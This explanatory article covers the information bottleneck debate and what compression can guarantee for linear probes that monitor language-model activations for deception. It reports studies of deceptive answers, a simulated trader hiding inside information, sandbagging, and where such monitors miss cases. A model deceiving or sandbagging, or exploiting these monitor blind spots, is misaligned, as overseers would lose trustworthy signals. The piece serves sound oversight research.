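# The information bottleneck debate and compressed monitors of model internals

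## What a compressed monitor is and what a guarantee for it could mean

A compressed monitor is a classifier that checks a much reduced version of a neural network's internal state for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as deception. The usual theoretical argument for reducing the state comes from the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for summarizing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Since 2017 researchers have disputed a larger claim built on the method, that deep networks compress their inputs as they learn and generalize well because they do. A monitor can work whether or not that claim is true. But if its designers call it trustworthy because it compresses, it matters what they think the compression guarantees.

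### A probe for deceptive answers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3 has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change. A monitor is a probe, or any other reader of activations, that runs while the model is in use and flags behaviour its operators do not want.

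Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, built a probe that can serve as a running example ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution). They took the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged them over the tokens of an answer, which left one vector x of 4,096 numbers per answer. The training answers came from role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, and another language model, GPT-4o, labelled them honest or deceptive. The probe itself is a logistic regression:

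p(deceptive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until deceptive answers score high and honest ones low.

Turning the score into a flag requires a threshold. Yoo and Skapars reused the datasets from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set their threshold so that only 1% of ordinary chat answers would be flagged. At that setting, a probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, including those of a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

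A compressed monitor first converts the activations x into a vector z, and its classifier uses only z. Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most, then searched among these for a useful subset. The search selected 8 to 15 directions, depending on the test, so z had 8 to 15 numbers. Other designs add noise to z or restrict it to a fixed set of values.

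### Why compress at all

Reliable examples of deception are scarce, which makes it hard to fit a probe with 4,096 weights. A linear probe of that size can perfectly separate 4,097 points in general position whatever their labels, so a perfect score on a few hundred training answers doesn't show that it can detect deception. A probe that reads only 15 numbers per answer can do this for at most 16 points. Besides compression, adding negative examples can also help. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and got better results by adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones. Compared with balanced training sets, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty detection. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive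 example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

A probe takes little computation to run, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only its own arithmetic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that catch requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model do the check. Compressing a monitor saves little of this computation, since it still has to read all 4,096 numbers before it can reduce them, but it can save storage. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, against 30 megabytes for 15 numbers per token. Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long-context activations into accelerator memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much as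 training on short prompts.

A compressed monitor is also easier to read, because a person can inspect 15 directions but hardly 4,096. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of their 100 directions from the training answers that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well the direction would carry over to other settings. A probe on the 19 top-rated directions reached an AUROC of 0.881 on the trader's reports, compared with 0.706 for the full probe. But readable features can reduce accuracy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once, did worse overall than a probe on the raw activations.

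The most ambitious hope for compression is that it will remove spurious cues, which are features that go with deception in the training data but not elsewhere. One of the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, seemed to track something close to morality, and gave a very high deception score to an employee character who honestly confessed to an earlier lie. In the experiments of Yoo and Skapars, the full probe had an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Restricting the probe to about 14 selected directions raised this to roughly 0.83. But they selected those directions using labelled examples of sandbagging, and an operator facing a new kind of deception would not have such examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier linear probes, points instead to the composition of the training data, which affects how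 well a probe separates the intended concept from spurious ones.

### Information in bits

Let Y be the label (honest or deceptive), X the activations and Z the compressed representation. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the activations. Weissman (2024), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, defines it as the average "surprise" of an outcome:

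H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If half of all answers are deceptive, H(Y) is 1 bit. If one in a hundred is deceptive, H(Y) is only about 0.08 bits, because guessing "honest" is nearly always right.

Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty once Z is known: I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y|Z) is the entropy that remains. Suppose Z is a simple flag that is right nine times out of ten, for honest and deceptive answers alike, and that both kinds are equally common. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

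| | Flag raised | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Given the flag, the odds on the label are 9 to 1, so the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bit. I(Z;Y) is therefore about 0.53 bit, which means a flag with 90% accuracy supplies just over half of the one bit needed to determine the label.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

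D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and its value depends on their order. The divergence from odds of 9 to 1 to even odds is 0.53 bit, but in the other direction it is 0.74 bit. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution in the table to the one that would hold if flag and label were unrelated (0.25 in every cell). This is also 0.53 bit.

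One theorem limits every monitor. If Z depends on Y only by way of X, as it does when a program computes Z from the activations, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing cannot add information. This is the data processing inequality, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves in a few lines. A reversible step loses no information, but any other step may lose some. The sandbagging result, in which a probe improved after most of its input was removed, is consistent with the inequality. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract, and a probe fitted to a few hundred role-playing answers is far from ideal. The smaller vector held no more information about deception than the full one, but it gave the fitting procedure fewer ways to go wrong.

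### The bottleneck objective

Lossy compression normally requires someone to specify in advance which errors matter. For speech or text nobody knows how to write that rule down. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed naming a second variable instead and keeping whatever helps to predict it. With a transcript as the second variable, a summary of a sound recording should keep the words. With the speaker's identity as the second variable, it should keep the voice. In the notation used here, the method looks for the random mapping from X to Z that minimizes

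I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term penalizes every bit that Z retains about the activations, and the second rewards bits about the label. At β = 0 the second term vanishes, and the best Z is a single point that carries no information. As β grows without limit, Z becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the solution. The probability of assigning x to a code z is proportional to

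p(z) · exp(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)))

In the running example, an answer tends to be assigned a code whose odds of deception match its own. Two answers with the same odds are encoded in the same way, however different they are otherwise.

The ideal behind this is an old one in statistics. A representation Z is sufficient for Y if it keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The full activations are trivially sufficient. A minimal sufficient representation can be computed from any other sufficient one, so it keeps no more information than sufficiency requires. For a deception monitor, the exact probability p(deceptive | x), a single number, would qualify, but nobody knows it, so the probe has to estimate it. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that the bottleneck relaxes this ideal by allowing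 random mappings and using β to set how much information about Y may be lost.

Papers differ in which term β multiplies, so their β values are not always directly comparable. Many later papers, including those on the variational information bottleneck (a trainable version that replaces the two terms with computable bounds), maximize I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). A large β means strong compression in this formula but weak compression in the 1999 one. One β is the reciprocal of the other, so 0.001 in the later convention corresponds to 1,000 in the original.

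### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Someone who says that a bottleneck makes a monitor trustworthy may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Accounting: the stated number of bits is the amount of information the representation really retains.
2. Generalization: the error measured in training carries over to new data of the same kind.
3. Transfer: it also carries over to data of a different kind.
4. Relevance: whatever the monitor discards does not matter for safety.

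Reducing the number of dimensions does not by itself establish the accounting claim, because an exact real number can hold unlimited information. In theory, a cut from 4,096 numbers to 15 need not reduce I(X;Z) at all. On a computer that stores each number in 16 bits, 15 numbers hold at most 240 bits, and the amount retained may be far lower. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that in a network without randomness and with smoothly increasing activation functions such as tanh, I(X;Z) is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. Even a correct count of bits guarantees little by itself, since a yes-or-no flag carries at most one bit even if it is always wrong.

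In 1999, Tishby and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of X and Y was known and set aside the question of how to get a good enough sample of it, so they did not prove the generalization claim. A designer with 300 labelled answers has only a sample, but can check generalization directly by holding some answers back from training and scoring the probe on those. This works for both compressed and uncompressed probes.

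A monitor that passes that check may still fail on different kinds of data. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on role-playing answers, it separated held-out role-playing answers perfectly, but did significantly worse on sandbagging than a probe trained on explicit instructions to be honest or deceptive. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a plain linear probe missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of those buried in very long prompts. Sometimes the test set already includes the different kind of data, but too little of it to move the average. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector that separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely recognized spontaneous deception, which is arguably the kind an overseer most needs to catch. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers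 from the smaller model were spontaneous.

The relevance claim would be the most useful one for oversight, but the bottleneck objective supports it only in a narrow sense, where "relevant" means predictive of the chosen label on the distribution that supplied the data. If the training set contains only instructed lies, a feature that marks spontaneous ones may predict nothing, and the objective rewards dropping it. The objective also rewards keeping a spurious cue that predicts the label in training. The problem is worse when a warning sign is rare. A sign that appears in one answer in a thousand has an entropy of about 0.011 bit, so a representation that ignores it loses at most that much information about the label, however serious the behaviour behind the sign. Information in bits depends on how often events occur, so it cannot replace the weighting by harm that a safety case needs.

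## The 2017 tanh experiment and its repetition with ReLU networks

The 1999 bottleneck method deliberately builds a compressed representation. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that deep networks form one on their own, layer by layer, as they learn to predict labels. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this idea on networks small enough to measure completely. If the idea is correct, the activations that a monitor reads have already lost much of the information the task doesn't need, which would help explain why the network does well on new inputs.

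### Twelve bits in, one bit out

Each input was one of 4,096 (2¹²) equally likely strings of 12 binary digits, so it carried 12 bits of information. The digits represented 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and each pattern was labeled 0 or 1 by a rule that gave the same result however the sphere was rotated. The two labels were about equally common, and the input determined the label almost completely (0.99 bits of mutual information). A network therefore had to pass on only about one bit of that information.

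The networks had up to seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function to the sum. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that saturates, or flattens out, at both ends, so tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is 0.99999. The final layer used a sigmoid, a similar curve between 0 and 1. The networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how each weight should change and then adjusts the weights slightly. Training lasted up to about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the procedure with 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and training sample.

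To measure the information in a layer, the 2017 experiment divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's output with its bin number. A layer of three units then has 30³ = 27,000 possible states. There were only 4,096 possible inputs, so the experiment could run all of them and count how many produced each state. In this literature, X denotes the network's input (not its activations) and T a layer's binned output. Because the input determines T, the mutual information I(X;T) equals the entropy of T. If every input produces a different state, I(X;T) is 12 bits. If the inputs are spread evenly over 64 states, it is 6 bits, and if they are spread evenly over two, it is 1 bit.

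The information plane is a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point on this graph and traces a path over the training epochs. A layer moves up when it becomes more informative about the label and left when it loses information about the input.

In the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the points rose for a few hundred epochs and then moved left for thousands. The 50 networks followed very similar paths. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second stage the compression phase and presented it as their main result, noting that the training objective had no term that rewarded compression.

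### The three claims

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an update of a 2018 conference paper, divided the theory into three claims and disputed them all:

1. Deep networks first fit their labels and then compress their inputs.
2. The compression causes their good generalization.
3. The noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.

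Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed a mechanism for the third claim. Early in training, different batches produce similar weight updates, so the average update is large compared with the variation between batches. They called this the drift phase. Once the training error is small, the updates differ more between batches and the weights move almost at random, which they called diffusion. In the network they plotted, the switch came at about epoch 350, when the paths also turned left. They argued that this random movement spreads the weights as widely as the small training error allows, and that this maximizes the uncertainty about the input given the layer, H(X|T). Since H(X) stays at 12 bits, a larger H(X|T) means the layer has less information about the input.

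Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby presented the second claim as a belief, writing that compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". Their own results were mixed. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label as they compressed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting largely to the compression phase. They left the information plane of larger networks to later work. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they looked only at how the weight changes varied from batch to batch, found the switch to diffusion, and took that switch as sufficient for compression.

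### The same network with ReLU

Most networks in practical use at the time had a different activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x). It is flat for negative inputs but rises without limit for positive ones. Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the tanh result with the original code, then replaced the tanh function with the ReLU in all layers except the last.

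ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the bins needed a new range. After training each network, Saxe and colleagues divided the range up to the largest activation it had reached into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and only the final sigmoid layer compressed. Both networks did well on test data.

A model with three neurons shows why. A single input X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, passes through one weight w and one activation function to give h = tanh(wX). As before, 30 bins between −1 and 1 turn h into T, and an output neuron completes the network. The probability of a bin with edges a and b is

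P(a ≤ h < b) = Φ(tanh⁻¹(b)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(a)/w)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The entropy of these 30 probabilities is I(X;T).

The top bin begins at 14/15, or 0.933, which tanh reaches when wX is 1.684. With w = 10, every input above 0.168 therefore lands in the top bin. These make up 43.3% of all inputs, and another 43.3% land in the bottom bin. These two bins contribute 1.05 bits to the entropy. The other 28 bins contain the remaining 13.4% of inputs and contribute 1.00 bit, for a total of 2.04 bits (the two parts are rounded). The table adds three more weights and, for comparison, a ReLU neuron with bins of the same width (1/15) that continue upward as far as needed.

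| Weight w | tanh: binned information (bits) | ReLU: binned information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.11 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

At w = 0.1, nearly all tanh outputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3 and use only about ten of the bins. At w = 1, they fill all 30 bins almost evenly, so the entropy of T is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. At w = 100, 98.7% of the outputs fall in the two end bins, and T is little more than the sign of X. With ReLU, the outputs for the negative half of the inputs always share the bin at zero, but those for the positive half spread over more bins as w grows. Each tenfold increase in w eventually adds half of log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits, to the entropy.

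Training moves a network down this table. With small weights, tanh units stay on the nearly straight middle of the curve, so the whole network can compute little more than a linear function. The weights have to grow for the network to learn anything else, and they did grow in the networks of Saxe and colleagues. As they grow, the binned information in a tanh layer rises and then falls, even if the network discards no information. The model discards none because tanh is reversible, and the true mutual information is infinite at every weight.

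Whether compression appears depends as much on how the bins are spaced as on the activation function. Saxe and colleagues repeated the tanh measurement with bin edges evenly spaced along each unit's summed input instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins where the tanh curve is flat. Most layers of the same network then showed no compression.

### Larger networks and a smoother measure

A toy task and crude bins might have produced these results by accident. Saxe and colleagues therefore trained networks on MNIST with layers of 784, 1024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units, where 784 is the number of pixels in an image. Instead of bins they used a kernel density estimator. It treats each layer as if a little Gaussian noise of variance σ² blurred its activations, and then asks how far the blurred activations of different images overlap. For P images with activation vectors h₁ to h_P, it gives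 an upper bound:

I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

The bound is zero if all the vectors coincide, and if they are all far apart, only the terms with i = j contribute and it is log₂ P, about 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images. With σ² = 0.1, the tanh layers compressed, but in the ReLU network again only the final layer did. This result comes from a single training run because of the computation required.

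On the original 12-bit task, the kernel estimator agreed with the binning estimate, as did a third method that uses the distance from each activation vector to its nearest neighbours. Softsign, which saturates at both ends but more slowly than tanh, produced modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none. All of these measurements add noise or rounding that the network itself does not have, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

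### Generalization without compression, and the reverse

Saxe and colleagues tested the second claim on linear networks, whose units output their summed input unchanged. The information in such a network can be calculated exactly when the inputs are Gaussian and a fixed amount of noise is added. A "teacher" network with random weights generated noisy labels, and a "student" network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned to imitate it.

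One student generalized well while its information about the input only rose. Another, trained with as many examples as it had inputs, overfitted badly, and its information about the input rose as well. They also trained tanh networks on just 30% of the 12-bit patterns. These overfitted somewhat while continuing to compress. Together with the earlier networks, this fills all four combinations:

| | Generalizes well | Overfits |
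|---|---|---|
| Measured information falls | tanh, original setting | tanh, 30% of the patterns |
| Measured information does not fall | ReLU; a linear student | a linear student with as many examples as inputs |

Such cases refute a general rule that networks generalize because they compress, but compression may still help in particular settings. Saxe and colleagues compared compression to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Networks at flat minima often generalize well, but other networks can too.

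The third claim was the easiest to test. Full-batch gradient descent computes each weight change from the entire training set, so it has no batch noise and no diffusion. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks this way and found about as much compression as with random batches. ReLU networks, including those trained on MNIST, also switched from drift to diffusion, but no compression followed. This undercuts the inference that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had drawn from MNIST. The theory also has a gap, because random wandering would produce a spread of weights across many training runs, while H(X|T) measures uncertainty about inputs within one trained network. Such a spread need not maximize H(X|T).

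One result from Saxe and colleagues is more favorable to the bottleneck theory. They gave a linear student network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the label and 70 were pure noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, as it must if the network is to ignore them. Total information about the input did not fall, so a designer who looked only at the total would have missed this change. The fall happened while the network was still learning from the other 30 inputs, with no separate phase afterwards.

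### The reply

Tishby and his student responded to the critique during the conference's 2017 review, on the public peer-review site OpenReview. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote the response's main charge: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly." The response included a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues replied with the kernel and nearest-neighbour measurements, and still found no compression with ReLU.

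Tishby's student Shwartz-Ziv (spelled "Schwartz-Ziv" in the 2017 paper) gives a more detailed defence in the doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Shwartz-Ziv objects that Saxe and colleagues used one range of bins for all layers and epochs, and one noise level for the kernel estimator, although the size of ReLU activations varies enormously. The thesis also lists later studies that found compression without saturating units.

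This objection has merit, because a bin width that suits a layer with activations in the hundreds will lump together everything in a layer whose activations stay below one. But it doesn't restore the original claims, because the network contains no bins, so no width is the correct one. In the 2018 abstract of *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe and colleagues rejected the three claims "in the general case". In 2019 they added that the claims reflect assumptions made to obtain a finite number.

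Some of the studies on Shwartz-Ziv's list avoid bins. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a second model to reconstruct images from the layers of ReLU convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across an image). The quality of the reconstruction gives a lower bound on the layer's information, and this bound first rose and then fell. Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, also used decoding models and reported compression in modern convolutional networks. But the lower bound can fall either because the layer lost information or because the same information became harder for the decoder to extract.

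### Bins that follow the activations

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the problem of scale. In their ReLU networks, the largest activations differed between layers and epochs by as much as a factor of 100. When the bins spanned a single range, some layers had all their values in the lowest bin at certain epochs. Chelombiev et al. therefore replaced the fixed bins with bins set separately for each layer and epoch, so that each held the same number of distinct activation values. As a check, they also ran a kernel estimator whose noise grew with the layer's largest activation.

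On the 12-bit task, the same ReLU architecture behaved differently across random initializations. Some networks compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers did neither. Averaged over 50 initializations, the ReLU curves were nearly flat. Networks using three other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus) compressed on average, though less than tanh networks. Measured compression therefore does not require saturation at both ends. These networks also did not show the regular sequence of phases from the 2017 paper.

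With adaptive bins, multiplying the weight by ten in the three-neuron ReLU model also multiplies the bin edges by ten, so the information stays the same and the steady rise in the table disappears. If a layer still compresses by this measure, growing weights alone can't explain it, and its activation patterns for different inputs may have become more alike. The choice of estimator can also determine whether compression is found with a given activation function. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with tanh, ReLU, softplus, Swish and leaky ReLU, and with standard binning they found compression only with tanh, whereas Chelombiev and colleagues had also found it with Swish.

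Chelombiev and colleagues also tested whether compression is linked to generalization. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly and kept them from overfitting, which is consistent with such a link. But across networks, test accuracy correlated significantly only with compression in the output layer, not in the hidden layers, so the result is of little use for a monitor that reads a middle layer. They acknowledged that their networks were tiny, their estimators were not rigorously derived and their compression score was ad hoc.

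Later studies were split. Drawing on a 2020 review by Bernhard Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues list six that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv is the first author of one of the six that did not observe compression, a study of ensembles of infinitely wide networks. Lorenzen and colleagues also made exact measurements on networks with rounded activations. They found compression in the last hidden layer with tanh, and none in the hidden layers with ReLU on the 12-bit task.

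### Reading a falling curve as a monitor's designer

Suppose the designer of a deception monitor plots the binned information in layer 15 over training and sees it fall. The designer can safely infer that more inputs now share a state at that bin width. A monitor that reads activations rounded just as coarsely could not distinguish those inputs, but one with full precision might. In the three-neuron model with w = 10, the inputs 0.5 and 1 produce outputs of 0.99991 and 0.999999996. These outputs fall in the same bin, but a probe with a large enough weight can separate them.

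The number of bits also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without any change in what the network does. If the weight of the ReLU neuron at w = 10 is divided by ten and the next weight is multiplied by ten, the output stays the same for every input, but the binned information drops from 5.11 to 3.33 bits. Saxe and colleagues make the same point with linear networks. Such a drop cannot be evidence of better generalization, since the two networks make identical predictions. Comparing bit counts between layers or models therefore partly compares their scales.

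Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, recommend testing the estimator before interpreting its curves. One such test is to change the number of bins. In the 2021 preprint of *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen and colleagues repeated both experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The tanh phases were visible each time, although the estimated number of bits rose. With ReLU and 30 bins the estimate failed, and later layers appeared to hold more information about the label than earlier ones, which is impossible for the true quantities by the data processing inequality. Passing this test isn't enough, because the tanh compression is still visible with 256 equal-width bins but mostly disappears when the bin edges are based on the summed input.

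Even a real loss of information may be bad for a monitor. The network learns to predict a different label from the monitor's, so it may lose distinctions that are useful only for monitoring. The total amount of information doesn't show whether this has happened. The designer can check by training the same probe on activations from before and after the information falls, then comparing the two probes on held-out examples of deception.

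To learn what else a layer has kept, a designer can train a decoder and report what it recovers. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image networks, using a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output. They also tested each layer with random weights to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. In seven of the nine networks, among layers with filters larger than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer and a share of between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. Compared with random weights, training raised recovery in some networks and lowered it in others. Spiridonov and colleagues describe the result as relative to the decoder and do not call it mutual information. Their measure gives most weight to the directions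 in which activations vary most, so a layer could lose a faint trace of deception with little change in the score.

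## Noisy and quantized networks: what binning had measured

Without the bins that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby added, the mutual information between a layer and its input is either infinite or constant, so it cannot fall during training. Later researchers made the network itself lose information, by adding noise or rounding, and measured again.

### Infinite or constant

A strictly increasing function such as tanh is reversible, so the output of one neuron identifies a real-valued input exactly, which takes infinitely many bits. Binning gives a finite estimate instead, and that estimate grows as the bins narrow. In the three-neuron tanh model with a weight of 1, the estimate is 4.88 bits with 30 bins and 14.8 bits with 30,000. Each further halving of the bin width adds about one bit.

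Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved the result for whole networks. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost all weights, meaning that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being an exception. The proof covers tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. An ordinary ReLU can send a whole range of inputs to zero, so I(X;T) is sometimes finite in networks that use it.

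The 2017 inputs were discrete, with only 4,096 patterns. With random weights, the probability that any of the 8.4 million pairs of patterns x and x′ gives a neuron the same sum (w·x = w·x′) is zero. Every pattern therefore has its own activation vector, and I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in every layer, before and after training. Many papers use nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), which makes this ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats.

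Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, recomputed the binned curves of the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins, and every curve tended to 8.3 nats. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, all layers stayed at about 9.21 nats throughout training, even with only two bins per unit. That value is ln 10,000, the maximum for the 10,000 test images. A layer with 128 two-bin units has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so hardly any two images share a pattern.

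The same holds for the language models that a deception monitor would read. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chat models, two different prompts produce different last-token activations with probability one, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. They then compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer tested. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.129 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They also recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from the activations at all token positions in a version of the model with weights rounded to 4 bits. Loss of the text from the activations therefore can't explain why a probe on last-token activations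 misses a lie. The theorem does not cover activations averaged over an answer, which Yoo and Skapars's probe reads.

A quantity that is the same for every network cannot show which network is easier to monitor. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which inputs fall into four equally likely groups, whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. Two networks each reduce an input to one number. Both numbers determine the label perfectly and carry infinite information about the input, so the bottleneck objective has the same value for each network. Thresholding the first network's number at one half gives the label exactly, but doing the same to the second's gives no information about the label.

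### Adding noise to every neuron

Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit:

T = f(previous layer) + Z

Here f is the layer's usual computation and Z is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The next layer receives the noisy values, so the network itself loses differences much smaller than σ.

A noisy network is useful as a model only if it resembles the networks people actually train. To check this, they trained convolutional networks on MNIST at several noise levels and counted errors on the 10,000 test images, averaging over eight random initializations:

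| Noise during training (σ) | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Noise up to σ = 0.1 did no measurable harm, and the hidden layers remained similar to those of the noiseless network. But Goldfeld and colleagues switched the noise off for the test, so the error counts show only that training with mild noise leads to equally good weights. The test did not measure how well the network classifies with the noise on, which is when its information is finite.

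Measuring that information is still hard. It is the difference between two entropies:

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over x of h(T | X = x)

Here h is differential entropy, which is entropy for continuous variables. To estimate h(T), Goldfeld and colleagues ran n inputs through the network and recorded each layer's output just before its own noise was added. They centred a Gaussian of width σ on each output and computed the entropy of the resulting mixture by random sampling. For h(T | X = x), they ran x through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers each time, and treated the outputs the same way. They called this the sample-propagation estimator.

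For a layer of d units with outputs between −1 and 1, they proved that the expected error is at most

(8c^d + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n)

where c is a fixed constant. Quadrupling the number of samples halves this bound. But each additional unit multiplies the first term by c, so the samples needed for a given accuracy grow exponentially with the width of the layer. A better estimator would not remove the problem, because every estimator of this entropy needs exponentially many samples in the worst case.

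Even for the small 2017 network, the error guarantee required far more samples than Goldfeld and colleagues used. Keeping the error below about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the height of their graph, required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples no longer changed the curves. That check is reasonable evidence that the estimates are accurate, but not proof, because repeated estimates can agree with each other and still share a bias, as they note in their appendix. With noise of around 0.1, avoiding that bias in the worst case takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples for a layer with d units. For a layer with 4,096 units, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this minimum is a number with 1,221 digits. Real activations may be far easier to measure than the worst case, but nobody can confirm that from agreement between estimates alone.

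### Four inputs and one neuron

What makes the information fall is easiest to see in a network with one noisy neuron, which Goldfeld and colleagues trained on four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. The neuron computes tanh(wx + b) and adds noise with σ = 0.01. Training settles on a bias b of about −2.3w, which places the steep part of the tanh curve between 1 and 3. The table gives the output for each input before the noise, and the information that remains after it, as the weight grows:

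| Weight w | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 3 | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.485 | −0.319 | −0.129 | 0.070 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.990 | −0.929 | −0.572 | 0.336 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | 1.51 |
| 3 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.999 | 0.970 | 0.81 |

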